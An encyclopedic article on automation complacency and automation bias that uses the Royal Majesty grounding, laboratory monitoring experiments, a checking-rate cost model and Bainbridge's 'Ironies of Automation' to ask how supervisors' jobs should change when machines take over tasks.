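# Automation complacency in aviation, driving, process control and medicine

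## What it means to supervise an automated system

Automation complacency is the tendency of people who supervise a reliable machine to check it less than they should, so that they miss its failures or notice them too late. The term comes from aviation safety. Researchers now also apply it to other settings where a person watches a machine work, including self-steering cars, industrial control rooms, hospitals, and ships, where one of the best-documented cases happened.

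### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

At noon on June 9, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston, a passage of about 41 hours, with 1,509 people aboard. Its autopilot could follow a programmed track and correct for wind and current as long as a satellite navigation (GPS) receiver gave it accurate positions. About 52 minutes after departure, the receiver's antenna cable came loose, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimated the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed, without allowing for wind or current. An east-northeasterly wind and sea then slowly pushed the ship off its track. By the Board's count, the crew missed the error for more than 34 hours.

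The receiver signaled the change by chirping for one second and showing "DR" (dead reckoning) and "SOL" (no valid satellite solution) in small characters on its screen. But it stood in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat, and the installer had not connected its switch for a loud external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but STN Atlas, the autopilot's manufacturer, had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark.

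The autopilot had its own alarm for bad positions, which sounded if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres from the one the autopilot calculated by dead reckoning. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed log, the two wrong positions agreed almost exactly and the alarm did not sound.

The officer on watch checked the ship's position every hour by plotting it on a paper chart, but he took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plot was bound to match the electronic map. The ship also had Loran-C, an independent radio navigation system based on land stations, which showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The second officer regarded it as a backup in case the GPS failed. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems twice on the last afternoon and found them about a mile apart, which seems inconsistent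 with how far the ship had drifted by then. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

On the evening of June 10, the crew had more chances to notice that the ship was off course. At about 7:20 p.m. the ship passed a radar target that the chief officer took for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably another buoy, well to the west, and glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it. The second officer relieved him at 8 p.m. and never saw the next buoy, but told the master that he had. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, then blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action. The depth alarm, which the officers normally set to 3 metres at sea, was still at its harbour setting of zero. At the normal setting, it might have alerted him as much as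 40 minutes before the grounding.

At about 10:20 p.m. the ship veered unexpectedly and the second officer switched to manual steering. The master ran to the bridge, saw on radar that Nantucket Island was less than 10 miles away, and ordered hard right rudder. Before the helmsman could respond, the ship struck Rose and Crown Shoal at 10:25, about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt. Damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

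### Supervisory control and takeover

The officers were doing what engineers call supervisory control, in which a machine performs the task and a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when needed. They had chosen the track and the source of position data. After that, they had to make sure the equipment worked and the ship stayed on course. The NTSB contrasted this role, in which the officer was "out of the control loop", with the older one, in which a watch officer gathered information about the surroundings and used it to control the ship.

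STN Atlas's navigation instructions described the navigator as an overseer who might lose interest in "a faultlessly functioning system", and proposed that later equipment should supervise the navigation automatically. Similar concerns had existed in aviation for two decades. Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, credits Sheridan and Farrell with first raising concern, in 1974, about pilots becoming supervisory controllers. Lisanne Bainbridge's essay "Ironies of Automation" made the general problem famous in 1983.

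Takeover is the moment when a person must resume control from the machine. Someone who has supervised well can begin to act at once, without first using the remaining time to work out what is going on. On the Royal Majesty, takeover came five minutes before the grounding. The second officer took the wheel at once, but he still believed that he was in the traffic lanes, and the master spent part of those minutes finding out where the ship was.

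### How complacency got its definition

In its report on the ship, the NTSB called the officers' failing "overreliance". People in aviation safety had by then used the word "complacency" for about twenty years. In 1976 NASA opened its Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary, confidential reports of hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The system's coding manual, which Prinzel quotes, defined complacency as self-satisfaction that can cause people to stop being vigilant because of "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state".

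The system's founders, Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), counted 1,464 reports in the first three months in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*. They warned that automation in the air and on the ground had brought human factors problems that people might not fully understand. One of their examples resembles the Royal Majesty case. In May 1976 the radar data processing at the Miami air traffic control centre failed for five minutes. The indicator for a frozen display also failed, so the controllers saw an apparently normal picture.

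Earl Wiener, a human factors researcher, took up the term in 1981 and defined complacency as "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion". His seminar paper, which Aerossurance's *Complacency* cites, was titled "Complacency: is the term useful for air safety?" According to Prinzel, Wiener had noticed that the word often appeared in incident reports and accident analyses, and proposed that researchers study it to develop countermeasures. Experiments came slowly, and one of the first that Prinzel describes dates from 1989.

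Both early definitions treat complacency as a mental state, which an investigator can only infer. They also make it sound like a character flaw, and that view persisted. The Flight Safety Foundation (1992) was still advising crew members to recognize and avoid a "natural tendency to lapse into a period of inattention". Later definitions focus on behaviour. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, find general agreement on three features: a person is monitoring an automated system, the monitoring falls below some optimal or normal rate, and performance suffers as a result.

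To call someone complacent is to say that they fell short of a particular standard, so it matters a great deal who set the standard and whether the person knew of it. Majesty Cruise Line's written instructions told officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes, but did not say how or require anyone to compare the GPS with Loran-C. The master asked for hourly plots and got them. When the NTSB faulted the officers, it relied mainly on an older, partly unwritten standard, the seafarer's practice of using at least two independent sources of position. It thought the officers might have dropped the practice because the GPS had been reliable for three and a half years.

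Counting how often a person looks is not enough either. The officers read coordinates off the GPS screen every hour while it displayed "DR", and none of them noticed the letters, although they all knew what they meant. They had seen them before during short losses of signal, when the radar map jumped about and the autopilot's alarm usually sounded. On this voyage the map was steady and no alarm sounded. The officers had probably come to rely on the alarm, which was meant to back up their own reading of the screen. The NTSB called this "primary/backup inversion", a phrase it borrowed from Wiener and his colleague Curry.

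Merritt and colleagues point out that the third feature, harm to performance, makes the definition somewhat circular, because the definition then includes the outcome it is supposed to explain. Some researchers would instead compare a person's monitoring with an optimal rate, regardless of the outcome. By that standard, the Royal Majesty's officers would have been just as complacent on a windless day, when dead reckoning might have brought them safely to the traffic lanes. SKYbrary's *Complacency* notes that other critics doubt the concept is precise enough to explain anything.

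For practical purposes, automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than an appropriate standard requires, and therefore missing a failure or catching it late. Accident reports rarely record poor monitoring that did no harm, so this definition suits the available evidence, but it leaves out a good deal of complacency that happened to cause no harm.

### Automation bias, and errors of omission and commission

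Automation bias is relying on a machine's advice instead of seeking and weighing the evidence oneself. It concerns how a person reaches a decision, whereas complacency concerns how well a person watches a machine. Someone whose bank pays the household bills automatically shows complacency if they stop reading the statements, and they may not notice for months that a company is charging twice. A traveller shows automation bias if they let a navigation app choose the route to the airport without considering the roadworks they drove past yesterday.

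The resulting errors come in two forms. An omission error is a failure to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, a writer leaves "form" where "from" should be because the spelling checker didn't underline it. A commission error is following a machine's wrong advice, as when the writer accepts the checker's "correction" of a surname that was already correct.

In practice the two concepts overlap, and Merritt and colleagues list errors of both omission and commission among the results of complacency. The Royal Majesty's officers made an error of omission when they failed to question the GPS while no alarm sounded. The chief officer made an error closer to commission when he accepted a radar target as the entrance buoy because it appeared where the electronic map had led him to expect it. The NTSB found that he and the second officer were both biased toward the map display in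 their decisions.

### Overload, fatigue and deliberate misuse

Overload, fatigue and deliberate misuse also make people miss failures, often in the same accident as complacency. An overloaded person has no time to check. A tired person may look at the right instrument and not take it in. A person who deliberately misuses a system knowingly breaks a rule, like a driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel so that the sensor registers hands on it. It is useful to distinguish these causes because they need different remedies.

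The NTSB ruled out fatigue in the Royal Majesty case. The second officer had slept about seven hours after his previous watch and napped for two more before the last one. The sea was calm, the visibility was good, and nothing in the report suggests that he was too busy. His false report about the buoy is harder to classify. It was deliberate and denied the master a chance to investigate, but he explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. He seems to have thought the lie was harmless because he trusted the display.

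Disregarding a machine can also be a considered choice rather than a lapse in monitoring. Billings and colleagues reprinted a pilot's account of a landing at San Francisco during which the ground proximity warning system sounded a command to pull up. The pilot knew it had sounded because the flaps had not extended fully and the crew was descending faster than usual to compensate. The pilot landed anyway, against the stated rule that crews obey every such command.

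A more recent case at sea shows how easily the label could be misapplied. In May 2022 one of the three GPS units on the bulk carrier Rosco Poplar began to feed false positions to the ship's electronic chart and radars. The ship came within 200 metres of a reef that vessels normally clear by about 1,500, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) summary *Pilotage competency assurance safety recommendation after near grounding in Great Barrier Reef* (2024). Despite the apparent similarity to the Royal Majesty, the ATSB's *Near grounding of Rosco Poplar, off Bond Reef, Hydrographers Passage, Queensland* points to the way the crew had divided the work. The master and the pilot had not settled who would watch what, and other tasks distracted the second mate from monitoring and lookout. Ashore, a traffic operator judged an unusual grounding alert to be an error, so the ship received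 no timely warning. Too much trust in the machine may have played some part on the bridge, but it cannot explain why the operator disbelieved an alert.

### Four kinds of supervision

What people supervise and how long they have to act vary by field. Airline pilots supervise an autopilot and flight computers that control the aircraft's path and speed. They may have minutes to sort out a failure in cruise but only seconds near the ground. A driver using partial driving automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road throughout, may have a second or two. Operators in refineries, chemical plants and power stations work mostly through screens and alarms to oversee many automatic controllers that regulate temperatures, pressures and flows. A disturbance there often takes minutes or hours to become dangerous. In medicine, the automation is usually decision support,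 software that gives alerts, findings or recommendations for a clinician to act on. The decisions could often wait for hours, but a busy clinician may give each alert only a few seconds. Takeover therefore matters most in cockpits and cars, while automation bias is the larger concern in medicine.

### Did the jobs keep up with the machines?

*On Your Watch*, a study that uses the Royal Majesty as its main example, argues that automation changes the work left to people rather than simply replacing human work with machine work. Automation also creates new ways to make mistakes and delays the point at which anyone can detect them. If that is right, employers who automate a task also need to redesign the job of the person who supervises it.

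Evidence in the NTSB report suggests that Majesty Cruise Line had not done so. The second officer learned the bridge system in three weeks aboard, alongside his other duties, with no curriculum, checklist or exam. STN Atlas sold classroom and simulator courses, but the cruise line bought none, and no international rule required it to. The hourly plot seems to be a habit from an earlier kind of navigation, and it lost most of its value as a check once the coordinates came from the same receiver that fed the map.

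But the same report supports other explanations. Raytheon, which made the receiver, and STN Atlas had made incompatible assumptions about how one device would signal to the other that its data were bad. If the installer had connected the external alarm, the officers would have learned of the fault shortly after leaving Bermuda, even with the same duties and training. The Board also cited research showing that people are generally poor at monitoring automated systems, which might limit how much any redesign of the job could help. And the second officer ignored warnings that would have alarmed a navigator of any period.

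The Board's finding of probable cause included the officers' overreliance, the poor training, the faulty design and the second officer's inaction, but a single grounding can't show how much each contributed. A comparison of aviation, driving, process control and medicine has a better chance of doing so, because these fields automated different tasks at different times and leave their supervisors very different margins for error. Did the supervisors' jobs change more slowly than the machines, and did that delay cause the failures?

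## Why people check reliable automation less

The main evidence that people monitor machines poorly comes from laboratory experiments. Researchers decide when the automation will fail and count how many failures people catch. They then compare the result with how people do without automation, a comparison that accident reports don't provide.

### The 1993 experiment

In the best-known of these studies, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested 40 non-pilots in two experiments. Each participant completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer.

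In the first experiment, each participant did three tasks at once. They manually kept a drifting marker on a target and managed the fuel supply, while also watching the engine gauges for malfunctions. An automated system detected many of the malfunctions, and the participant had to catch the ones it missed.

The researchers varied how often the automation caught malfunctions. It consistently caught about 88% of them for some participants and a little over half for others. For the rest, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Participants whose automation switched levels caught 82% of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose automation stayed at one level caught 33%. This difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

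*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017), a review of this research, reports that people who watched the gauges without automation caught over 70% of malfunctions. People with steady automation therefore caught fewer than half as many of the malfunctions it missed as they probably would have caught without it.

In the second experiment the participants had only the gauges to watch. They caught nearly every failure, whether or not the automation's reliability varied.

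So people were able to do the monitoring, but they did not keep it up while also doing two manual tasks. The marker drifted off target as soon as they neglected it, but a gauge they had neglected usually turned out to be fine. An employer who automates one task and fills the time saved with two others recreates the conditions of the first experiment.

The sharp contrast was between steady and changing reliability, rather than between more and less reliable automation. Perhaps ten minutes of poor reliability gave people a new reason to check. The level of reliability also seems to matter. Merritt and colleagues cite another experiment in which people caught more failures when reliability was lower, though still fewer than when they did the task manually.

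The main weakness of the 1993 study is that its automation was less reliable than real equipment. Even the better automation missed about one malfunction in eight, a rate no airline would accept in an autopilot.

### When failures are rare

Molloy and Parasuraman addressed that weakness in 1996, in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*. The automation failed only once in a 30-minute session, either early or late. Many participants who also had manual tasks missed the failure, and more missed it when it came late. Automation still failed far more often than it does for real crews, but participants had no earlier failures to make them more watchful.

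An older experiment, in which the automation rarely failed, found much less complacency. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had 40 university students monitor a simulated radar console for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students had to notice whenever two on the same path were at the same altitude. Half of the students had a computer aid that displayed a message when it found such a pair. The aid found 22 of the 24 pairs, missing one about a quarter of an hour into the session and another near the end.

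The 20 aided students caught 35 of the 40 conflicts that the aid missed, and the 20 unaided students caught 36 of the same 40. The researchers had expected the aided students to stop searching for themselves and to get worse as the session went on. Every miss in either group came in the last half hour. The two groups also rated their own attention, boredom and effort similarly.

The only clear difference was in speed. At the first failure, the aided students took 28 seconds on average to notice the conflict, against 14 seconds for the others. A few very slow students accounted for much of that gap. At the second failure, the times were 26 and 24 seconds, a difference that chance could easily explain. The aided students may have learned from the first miss that the aid could fail.

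The task partly explains why the effect was so small. The students had no tracking task to distract them, so their situation was closer to the second 1993 experiment than to the first. Each conflict also stayed on the screen for 90 seconds, so a student who had begun to check half as often could still catch it.

Thackray and Touchstone suggested that their instructions were another reason. They had told the aided students that backing up the computer was an important part of the task, and in their experience students took such instructions seriously. If they were right, defining the supervisor's job clearly helps, at least for two hours. They warned against reading more into the result, because they thought only long field studies with infrequent failures could show how controllers would behave with real equipment.

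The aid was also useful, and any harm from complacency has to be weighed against such benefits. Without the aid, students took an average of about 20 seconds to notice a pair in the first hour and 30 in the second. With it, they located a pair in under 7 seconds after a message and did not slow down.

### Looking without noticing

To find out what people are doing when they miss an automation failure, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) recorded the eye movements of air traffic controllers who used an aid that predicted conflicts. When the aid failed to point out a conflict, controllers were more likely to miss it than when they worked without the aid. Those who missed it had looked less at the radar display and had turned to the work the aid didn't do for them.

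In two studies, people still missed failures of the automation after researchers moved the automated gauges into easier view. One study put the gauges in the centre of the screen. The other, by Duley and colleagues in 1997, superimposed them on the tracking task, so that participants following the marker had the gauges in view as well. Merritt and colleagues conclude that the cause lies in where people direct their attention, and not simply in where their eyes rest. The officers of the Royal Majesty did something similar when they read coordinates off a screen that also displayed "DR".

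People's minds can also wander from the task. In their review, Gouraud and colleagues describe a simulator study in which pilots' minds wandered more often when the automation did more and they were not interacting with it. The reviewers suggested that complacency might cause mind wandering, since people who trust a system have attention to spare, but that mind wandering could also cause complacency.

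Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian then tested the idea in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018). They asked 16 volunteers to supervise an autopilot that steered an unmanned aircraft around obstacles. The autopilot chose the wrong side in 40% of cases on one day and 7% on another. About every two minutes, the researchers used a second screen to ask the volunteers what they had been thinking about.

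Participants trusted the worse autopilot less and found it more demanding, but their minds wandered about as often with either. Mind wandering increased over time, with thoughts unrelated to the task making up 30% of answers in the first ten minutes and 47% in the last ten. With 16 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect of reliability. Still, the results suggest that some poor monitoring comes from long, monotonous watching and would occur even if the supervisor distrusted the machine.

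### Expertise, practice and temperament

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects both novices and experts and that simple practice does not cure it, though this does not apply to training with deliberate automation failures. They conclude much the same about automation bias, which they found in teams as well as individuals.

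In an experiment by Victor Riley, which Gawron (2019) summarises in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, participants sorted characters into letters and numbers while correcting the position of a marker, and could hand the sorting to an automatic aid. When the aid began to fail, a third of the pilots he tested kept using it for the whole period of failure. Expertise seems to have helped the other two thirds. The study measured whether people used the aid, but not how closely they watched it.

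Some people may be more prone to complacency than others. In 1993 Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published a questionnaire meant to measure this tendency. It asks, for example, whether people feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. In 2001 Prinzel and colleagues gave it to 40 students, who then did three tasks much like those in the 1993 experiment. Gawron reports that students who scored above the median on the questionnaire were worse at monitoring the automation.

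High scorers on the complacency questionnaire also did worse at the manual tracking task. This doesn't fit the theory well, because someone who neglects the automated task in favour of the manual ones should do the manual ones at least as well as anyone else. High scorers also reported more everyday lapses, such as failing to notice signposts, and scores on the two questionnaires were strongly correlated (about 0.71). The complacency questionnaire may therefore partly measure how attentive people are in general.

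Merritt and colleagues wrote a newer questionnaire, which asks directly about monitoring when busy, and tried it on 475 people online. They also asked how often respondents would check a machine in various imagined situations. Attitudes to monitoring correlated with those answers at a magnitude of 0.42, accounting for roughly 18% of the variation. Scores on the older questionnaire did not correlate significantly with the answers. Nobody observed the respondents at work, where people who say they would check a machine often may not do so.

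### When checking less is the right choice

Checking automation takes time from other work, and a person who checked a dependable machine every few seconds would waste most of that time. Someone who checks less often and misses a failure may therefore not be at fault.

Suppose a supervisor checks a machine n times an hour at even intervals, and each check costs k. The machine fails p times an hour on average, and a failure costs c for every hour that it goes unnoticed. The checks then cost kn an hour. A failure can begin at any moment between two checks, so on average it lasts for half an interval, or 1/(2n) hours, before the next check reveals it. Failures therefore cost pc/(2n) an hour, and the total hourly cost is

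kn + pc/(2n).

More frequent checks raise the first part and lower the second. The total is smallest when one small increase in n adds exactly as much to the first part as it takes off the second. That happens when k = pc/(2n²), so the best rate is

n = √(pc/2k).

The figures below compare two hypothetical machines, with k = 1 and c = 20,000 in the same unit of cost.

| | Less reliable machine | More reliable machine |
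|---|---|---|
| Failures per hour (p) | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Best number of checks per hour (n) | 10 | 1 |
| Average delay before noticing a failure | 3 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Average cost of one failure | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Total cost per hour | 20 | 2 |

The second machine fails a hundredth as often as the first, and its supervisor should check it a tenth as often. Each failure then lasts ten times longer and does ten times the damage, but the combined total of checking effort and failure damage falls by nine tenths. If the supervisor kept making ten checks an hour out of caution, that total would be 10.1, about five times what it needs to be. An investigator who arrived after one of the rare failures would see only that the supervisor had been checking once an hour, and might well call the supervisor complacent.

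Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that even the best possible schedule of checks leaves gaps, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher has to work out the best rate of checking and then show that the person checked less often. The 1993 experiment measured how many failures people caught but did not establish how often they should have checked.

Bagheri and Jamieson later tried to supply the missing standard. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, they built a model that assigned penalties to the ways people can divide their attention in a similar flight simulation, and applied it to earlier data. People with steady, highly reliable automation did incur larger penalties than necessary, but their monitoring became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson thought was inconsistent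 with complacency.

In their model, the best strategy was also the same however reliable the automation was, whereas in the calculation above it depends heavily on how often the machine fails. Two reasonable ways of setting up the problem can therefore lead to different conclusions about whether the same person is complacent, which makes it hard in practice to measure complacency against an optimum.

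People seem to weigh risk to some extent. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 drivers in a simulated car that allowed them to watch videos while it drove. The drivers looked at the video 42% of the time in good conditions and 27% of the time in heavy rain, when the car swerved slightly and half their pay was supposedly at stake. They also watched the road more after the automation failed, then less again once it recovered. All of them drove in good conditions first, but if familiarity had any effect, it should have made them more relaxed on the second drive.

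The simple formula does not explain the 1993 result, however. Automation that alternates between two levels of reliability fails, over a whole session, at a rate midway between them. If people decided how much to check from the failure rate alone, participants whose automation varied in reliability should have caught about as many failures as the constant-reliability groups did on average, but they caught more than twice as many. A rational person might well check more when a machine's reliability keeps changing, because its recent record is a poorer guide, but the formula does not account for this.

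Most of the formula's doubtful assumptions make rare checking look safer than it is. One is that every check reveals any failure present. If a person notices a failure in only half of their checks, as can happen when they look at a gauge while thinking about something else, the average delay in noticing it triples, because they often miss it in one or more checks. The best rate of checking then rises by about 70%.

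Another assumption is that damage builds up steadily. On the Royal Majesty, the error did almost no damage until the ship ran aground. When the harm comes all at once like this, the average delay before someone checks is a poor guide to the risk. If a failure becomes a disaster after ten minutes, a supervisor who checks once an hour has only a one in six chance of looking in time.

The supervisor must also know how often the machine fails. At 0.0001 failures an hour, the average wait for a failure is 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. Most people will have seen one failure or none by then, and can't tell such a machine from another that fails ten times as often. Yet the less reliable machine needs about three times as many checks. Personal experience is therefore least informative about the machines that people find most reassuring, and an employer or manufacturer with records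 from many machines is better placed to decide how often to check.

Finally, a check immediately takes up the supervisor's own time, while a failure may mainly hurt passengers, patients or the company. If a supervisor bears only a hundredth of the damage, the checking rate that suits them is a tenth of the rate that is best for everyone together. This is a reason to write a checking rate into the job rather than leave it to the supervisor.

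### Is complacency a "folk model"?

Moray and Inagaki accepted that complacency could exist and asked for a better measure of it. Sidney Dekker criticized the concept itself in papers with David Woods in 2002 and Erik Hollnagel in 2004. They argued that complacency and several other popular ideas in the study of human error were folk models, meaning everyday notions that sound scientific but explain little.

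They complained that such a term replaces one label with another instead of breaking behaviour down into parts that researchers could study. If a missed warning is the only evidence that a crew was complacent, complacency cannot also explain why they missed it. An explanation of this kind can never be proved wrong and can be applied to almost any accident.

In a 2008 reply, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the related ideas of situation awareness (knowing what is going on around one), mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure these through behaviour, bodily signs and people's own ratings, and can tell them apart from performance. They also cited a large body of experiments.

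The reply is convincing for laboratory studies. The 1993 researchers compared conditions that could have produced the same result, and did when people had only one task. Thackray and Touchstone predicted an effect and mostly failed to find it, so the idea can evidently fail a test. Researchers can also use eye tracking to measure how much someone monitors, whether or not that person missed anything. But Dekker and his colleagues' criticism still applies to an accident report in which the only sign of complacency is the accident. Answering it would require a record of what the crew checked and some standard for what they should have checked.

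Trust is a less certain part of the explanation. It seems obvious that people who trust a machine more will check it less and so miss its failures. In 2022 Griffiths and colleagues found some support for this in simulated air traffic control. When people's trust rose above their own average, they became slower to deal with conflicts that the automation had missed.

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, repeated the study with 204 students, this time comparing two versions of the automation. For half of the students, it resolved conflicts by itself. For the others, it only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student had to decide what to do. Both versions failed on the same 6 of 30 conflicts.

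When the automation missed conflicts, the students with the more powerful version caught about as many as the others but took 12 seconds longer to resolve them. This resembles the slowing that Thackray and Touchstone saw at the first failure, and supports the general finding that people recover less well when automation has been doing more of the task.

The students' results did not support the earlier finding on trust. Across the two groups, each one-point rise in a student's trust, on a ten-point scale, was associated with about 1.4 times the odds of catching a conflict the automation had missed. The researchers suggest that trust may have risen as students learned to predict what the automation would catch. In that case, trust would reflect a better understanding of the machine rather than a readiness to ignore it.

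In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) gave 17 military aviators a set of simultaneous tasks, each with optional automation. The aviators' ratings of their own trust did not predict how much they used the automation, but they were more likely to accept a prompt to switch it on when their workload was high. The sample was small, and people who use automation may still monitor it. In a sonar study from the same year, *Training SONAR spatial interpretation using virtual reality*, only some participants showed over-reliance, so averages may hide a few people who account for most of the problem.

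In Griffiths and colleagues' experiment, workload was a better predictor than trust of whether students caught conflicts that the automation had missed. When a student's workload rose one point above their own average, the odds of catching a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. Fatigue also lowered the odds, but by less. Employers can't easily change how much operators trust a machine, but they can decide how many other tasks operators have while monitoring it.

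## What must change in a job when a machine takes over the task

Employers can change more about a supervisor's job than the number of other tasks. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating a task changes almost everything about the work that remains. Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants and relied more on reasoning than on measurement, but much of the argument applies wherever a person must take over from a machine.

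### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) describes designers who see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so automate as much of the work as they can. The operator is left with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody planned as a job. Typically the operator has to watch the automation and, when it fails, take over or call someone who can.

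An operator usually takes over from the machine because something is wrong with the plant, which calls for more skill than usual. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-judged actions, whereas a novice overshoots and has to correct. Skill at the controls fades without use, so an operator who has only watched for years may handle them like a novice. Such an operator also can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy handling.

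The operator also has to diagnose the fault, which requires knowing how the plant behaves. People learn this by controlling the plant and seeing what happens, and they remember little of it if they are only taught it in a classroom. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had gained in years of manual work, and that their successors would never acquire those skills.

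Operators need to know what the plant is doing at the moment as well as how it works in general. Operators of manual plants sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act with much less knowledge of the plant's current state.

Bainbridge cited research from 1950 to argue that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. That limit seems too short, since Thackray and Touchstone's students did well for most of two hours. The usual solution to lapses in attention is an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log may not help, because people can write down numbers without taking them in, as the Royal Majesty's officers did.

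A company has a computer make complex decisions because the computer can decide faster and weigh more factors than a person. The operator therefore can't check each decision as the computer makes it, and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the company automated the decisions because human judgement was not good enough, human judgement is a doubtful check on them, and Bainbridge called monitoring them an "impossible task".

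Automation removes the easy parts of an operator's work and makes the hard parts harder. The better it works, the less practice the operator gets, so Bainbridge suggested that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training. The argument is weaker when a machine can stop the process safely and cheaply, because then nobody has to take over in a hurry.

### Duties and information

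Engineers had often assigned tasks by listing what people and machines each do best. Bainbridge agreed with critics who thought this insufficient, because it leaves out how the two will work together and how the person will stay competent. A fuller analysis has to cover at least six parts of the supervisor's job: duties, information, time to act, practice, authority, and staffing or workload. This list is not Bainbridge's, but most of it follows from the argument above.

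Suppose a grower looks after a greenhouse of tomatoes, opening the roof vents and adjusting the heating by hand several times an hour. The company then installs a controller that does both, using a temperature sensor.

The grower's duties now include watching the controller, even if no one has written that down. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) cites a 1996 experiment as showing that a fully automated task becomes an additional monitoring task. If the company deletes "vents and heating" from the job description and adds more pruning, the grower has little reason to check the temperature until the leaves wilt. Adding "oversee the climate system" is hardly better, since it doesn't specify what to check, how often, or against what standard.

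Automation changes the information a grower gets, because the grower no longer has to be in the greenhouse to control it. A grower who opens vents by hand feels the heat and notices when a vent is stiff, but a screen shows only what its designer chose to display. If the temperature sensor starts to read too low, the screen shows a normal temperature while the greenhouse overheats, and an alarm that uses the same sensor stays silent. The grower therefore needs a separate thermometer to check the sensor.

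Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If one greenhouse vent jams, the controller opens the others wider and the temperature stays normal. The grower may learn of the jam only on a hot day, when the other vents are already fully open. A display of vent positions would reveal it earlier. Bainbridge wanted automation to detect such unusual movements and to fail obviously, but warned that too many flashing lights would confuse operators.

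### Time to act and practice

Suppose the plants begin to suffer 30 minutes after the vents close on a sunny morning. Before automation, the grower would have noticed the warmth building. Now a high-temperature alarm sounds 20 minutes after the vents close, and cranking them open by hand takes 10 minutes. The grower can protect the plants only by starting at once, with no time to walk over or find the crank. An alarm that sounded as soon as the vents closed unexpectedly would give the grower the full 30 minutes.

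How much a person can contribute depends on how quickly a failure does harm. Bainbridge thought that operators could take over manually if they had several minutes to work out what was happening. With less time, they might use well-rehearsed actions to hold the process steady while they think. When a failure does damage within seconds and without warning, only a reliable automatic response will work. Bainbridge argued that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

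Before automation, the grower got practice from the daily work. Afterward, the company has to schedule it, for instance by having the grower run the vents by hand one morning a week. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or time on a simulator where that was impractical. A very simple simulator can teach the basic behavior of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions.

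No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than set responses. Procedures can't cover every situation either, yet companies train operators to follow instructions and then depend on them to think for themselves when the instructions don't apply. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend this criticism to the field's usual remedies, including training, procedures and design, which they think can increase the problems they are supposed to solve. Weekly practice in mild weather, for example, might make the greenhouse grower confident without preparing them for a heatwave.

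### Authority and staffing

Authority is the power to overrule or stop the machine. A company that bought the controller to save fuel might require the grower to phone an energy manager before switching to manual. If the manager takes 15 minutes to answer, half the available time is gone. The grower is still responsible for the crop but can no longer act alone to save it.

Formal rules do not always determine how operators use their authority. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night when no managers were present. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, since a job of only monitoring is boring and carries great responsibility, yet gives little chance to develop the ability to handle that responsibility.

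Staffing often changes because automation appears to free people's time. Now that the controller does the daily work, the company might put the grower in charge of six greenhouses. This is easy on an ordinary day, but if a power cut closes the vents in all six and sets off an immediate alarm, the grower can reopen the vents in at most three within 30 minutes. The company staffed for normal days, but it should also have considered the worst takeover it could reasonably expect. If the greenhouses could fail only one at a time, one grower might be enough.

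Workload can also rise while the automation is working. Bainbridge described a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer aid. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer was extra work.

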